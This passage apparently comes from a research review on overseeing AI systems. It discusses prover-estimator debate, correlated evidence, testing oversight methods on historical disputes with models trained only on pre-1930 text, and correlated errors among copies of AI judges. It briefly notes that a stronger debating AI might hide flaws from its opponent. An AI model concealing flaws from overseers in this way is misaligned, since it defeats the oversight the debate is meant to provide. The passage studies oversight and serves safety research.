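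Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is a shorter account of the method. In a comment on it, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem of hidden flaws is. It is unclear how often an honest debater can find a short, stable argument for what she knows. Irving also explained that the proof assumes Alice and Bob have similar knowledge, so a much stronger Alice might still hide things from Bob. AISI lists the method as untested in its agenda and invites researchers to try it with people.

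### Why debate does not yet handle correlated evidence

Even if a series of debates leads to the right verdict on each of three honesty tests, the separate verdicts do not show whether a single flaw could make all three tests misleading. Bowkis and colleagues see this problem in most existing methods. In prover-estimator debate, Bob does estimate how the parts might fail together, but the next round examines only his probability for one part. The proof gets around this limitation by requiring an argument that holds however the errors are connected, and by assuming that an honest Alice knows the right answer to every part. But in a safety assessment, the best available answer to many of the parts is only a probability.

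Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. They leave open whether a judge can tell that the evidence is independent. Geologists had to decide this about Wegener's fossils, rocks and climates. An overseer could have the AI systems debate whether it is independent, by asking one to name a single mistake that would invalidate two of the tests. This would help only if at least one debater could think of the mistake.

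Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence instead. An agent would design a few new studies to replace a large collection of papers, and researchers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the papers' conclusions. People could then examine the connections among five studies rather than five hundred. But if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, new studies that score well may share it too.

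### Tests on questions with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on questions that experts can settle but laypeople cannot. Laypeople judge an AI's answers with and without the method, and researchers compare their verdicts with the experts'. These tests are cheap enough to cover hundreds of questions, but they cannot show whether a method corrects mistakes that experts share. For example, a method could help laypeople judge as well as nineteenth-century physicists did and still leave them with those physicists' mistaken belief in the ether.

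Another proposal is to use research completed after a model's training data ends. The model cannot have memorised the result, and the question was once open for experts too. There are more cases for older models, because more research has appeared since their training, but these models are less capable. The answer can still leak through an early draft or, as with the cancer trials, through a database updated after the result. Published research also leaves out many projects that failed. A company could correct for this by including abandoned projects from its own records.

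Testing a method on historical disputes would show how well it works when most experts are wrong for decades. But modern models are trained on text that includes how the disputes ended, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably. Some developers therefore train models only on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on English text published before 1930. Its developers scanned the pages with conventional software because newer AI tools sometimes insert present-day facts into old documents.

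Researchers can check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data by asking the model about events after its cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 dated events. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is reassuring only if the model can recall events from before the cut-off.

These models are still limited. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models did better when they had to write their own answers.

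Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a model trained only on old text judges a scientific dispute like the one over drift. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) comes closer than most work, with an experiment on historical cosmology, but part of the experiment used a modern model that almost certainly already knew modern astronomy. The results therefore show how further training changed the model's explanations, but they cannot show that it would have reached a new cosmology from the old evidence.

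### A trial on continental drift in 1930

Talkie's training text ends at a convenient time for a trial on continental drift. Researchers could give the model what geologists had published by the end of 1929 for and against drift and its rivals. They would have to leave out Willis and Schuchert's articles of 1932 and the Danish measurement of 1936. Some copies of the model would judge the idea from this evidence alone, some after also reading one advocate's argument, and some after also reading a debate. Each would estimate the probability that continents had moved and say whether the idea deserved more research.

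The people running the trial could also bias it through their own knowledge of the outcome. Someone who knows that drift was accepted may choose the evidence that turned out to matter and omit the false leads. A fixed rule would prevent this, such as including every article on the subject from a set list of journals. Modern AI debaters would also know the outcome, so the debaters should either be historical models or be allowed only to quote from the file.

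Besides asking about later discoveries such as the spreading sea floor, the researchers could give some copies of the judge a false file in which the fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic do not match. A judge that uses the evidence should give continental drift a lower probability after reading the false file. If its estimate stays the same, it is probably either remembering the outcome or ignoring the file.

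On Fano and Macchia's figures, the evidence of the early 1930s supports a probability for continental drift of anywhere from 5 to 81 per cent, depending on how many lines of evidence are independent. A judge that gave 30 per cent and recommended more fieldwork might therefore have reasoned better than one that gave 95. Finding out which judge's probabilities are more reliable requires a large set of disputes, including forgotten ideas that failed. Even with 40 disputes, a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time could score about 14 percentage points higher or lower by chance. A set of that size is enough to tell a good method from guessing, but not to choose between two good methods.

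The model's limitations would also affect the result. Talkie was trained only on English text, and American geologists were more hostile to continental drift than many Europeans, so its judgments may reflect their prejudice. It may also not be capable enough to follow the geophysics. The most useful comparison is therefore between copies of the same model with and without a particular criterion or kind of debate, since both would have the same weaknesses.

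### Keeping several research programmes alive

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Nielsen argue that science needs people working on many promising ideas for a long time, because nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. Nielsen's examples include the Pioneer spacecraft, which in the 1990s were slightly away from where physicists expected them to be. Some people hoped this would lead to a new theory of gravity, but the accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction. Nielsen thinks nearly all such anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations like this one. His example therefore also shows a drawback of supporting many research programmes, which is that most will fail. A field can sustain many of them only if most stay small.

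Patel concludes that AI scientists should start with different biases. Otherwise, a hundred copies of one model may amount to a single programme, because they will tend to find the same ideas promising and give up at the same point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that when copies of the same Qwen3 model acted as judges, their errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so extra copies add almost no independent judgement. Mixing models does not always help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

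Telling copies of the same model to disagree may not be enough to preserve a correct minority view. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in a correct minority gave in 16.5 per cent of the time, and those in an incorrect minority 8.6 per cent. In panels that mixed models and gave them different personas, correct minorities gave in 11.1 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 27.8 per cent. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent but did not improve the copies' accuracy. An overseer who wants to preserve minority views should therefore use different models and collect their separate verdicts before they talk.

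### How should effort be divided?

The philosopher Miriam Solomon judges a scientific community more by how it divides its effort among theories than by how each member reasons. In her view, stubborn or ambitious scientists can serve the community well if their biases do not all favour the same theory and each theory gets attention in line with its empirical successes. In 2001 she wrote that a community should reach consensus only when one theory has all the empirical successes, and she thought plate tectonics had met this standard.

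Oreskes disagrees, because plate tectonics had many successes in the 1960s but left unexplained some facts about the Earth's interior and some long-lasting features of the continents. If no theory has ever had all the successes, Solomon's standard would never allow a consensus. In *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, a class presentation on Oreskes's criticism, Wesloh points out that in 1994 Solomon had required only that the chosen theory have greater empirical success than its rivals. This version is more practical, though it leaves open how large the lead must be before a funder stops supporting the others.

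Solomon also wants funders to support dissenters, whom she considers marginalised. Oreskes replies that dissenters in science are not always underprivileged. Solomon's position is easier to defend if it covers only productive dissent, which leads to successes that other theories lack. But Wesloh asks how anyone can recognise such dissent except in hindsight.

A company that runs AI agents can decide how they divide their effort, which nobody can do for a whole field of human scientists. It could assign a tenth of its agents to work on the hypothesis that the honesty training did nothing, even if that idea was unpopular with the other agents. To meet Oreskes's objection, it could renew the group's budget only if the group devised a test whose result should differ depending on whether the training had worked. This standard is easier to apply in advance than one based on eventual success, and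 a group that only repeated its doubts would fail it.

### When communication ends a search too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a mathematical model to study how communication affects a scientific community. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this yet. She uses whichever method she thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she communicates with. If every scientist sees everyone's results, a few unlucky early ones can send the whole community back to the old method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree, but they settle on the better method more often.

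Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the American doctor Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right. If fewer researchers had trusted Palmer's result, someone might have found the bacteria earlier.

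Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that limiting communication helps mainly on hard problems, for instance when the methods are almost equally good, the community is small or each experiment provides little data. Otherwise, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. Zollman's result is therefore a reason for caution when methods are hard to tell apart, but it does not show that scientists should generally communicate less.

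AI agents that write to a shared record resemble Zollman's fully connected community. Suppose ten agents are testing a method that works, but each experiment has a 20 per cent chance of making it look useless. If all ten abandon the method when the first agent reports a failure, there is a 20 per cent chance that they give up after one experiment. If each runs its own experiment before seeing the others' results, and the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if the agents are copies of one model and the failure comes from a mistake they would all make, the chance that all ten fail is 20 per cent even when they work separately.

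An overseer can separate the agents by delaying access to the shared record until each group has recorded its own result. Making their mistakes independent is harder, and may require different models as well as different instructions. Bowkis and colleagues propose comparing ways of organising teams of people and agents by testing them on research problems whose solutions appeared after the models were trained. The same trials could compare how often groups abandon the right answer when they share everything from the start and when they record their own results first.
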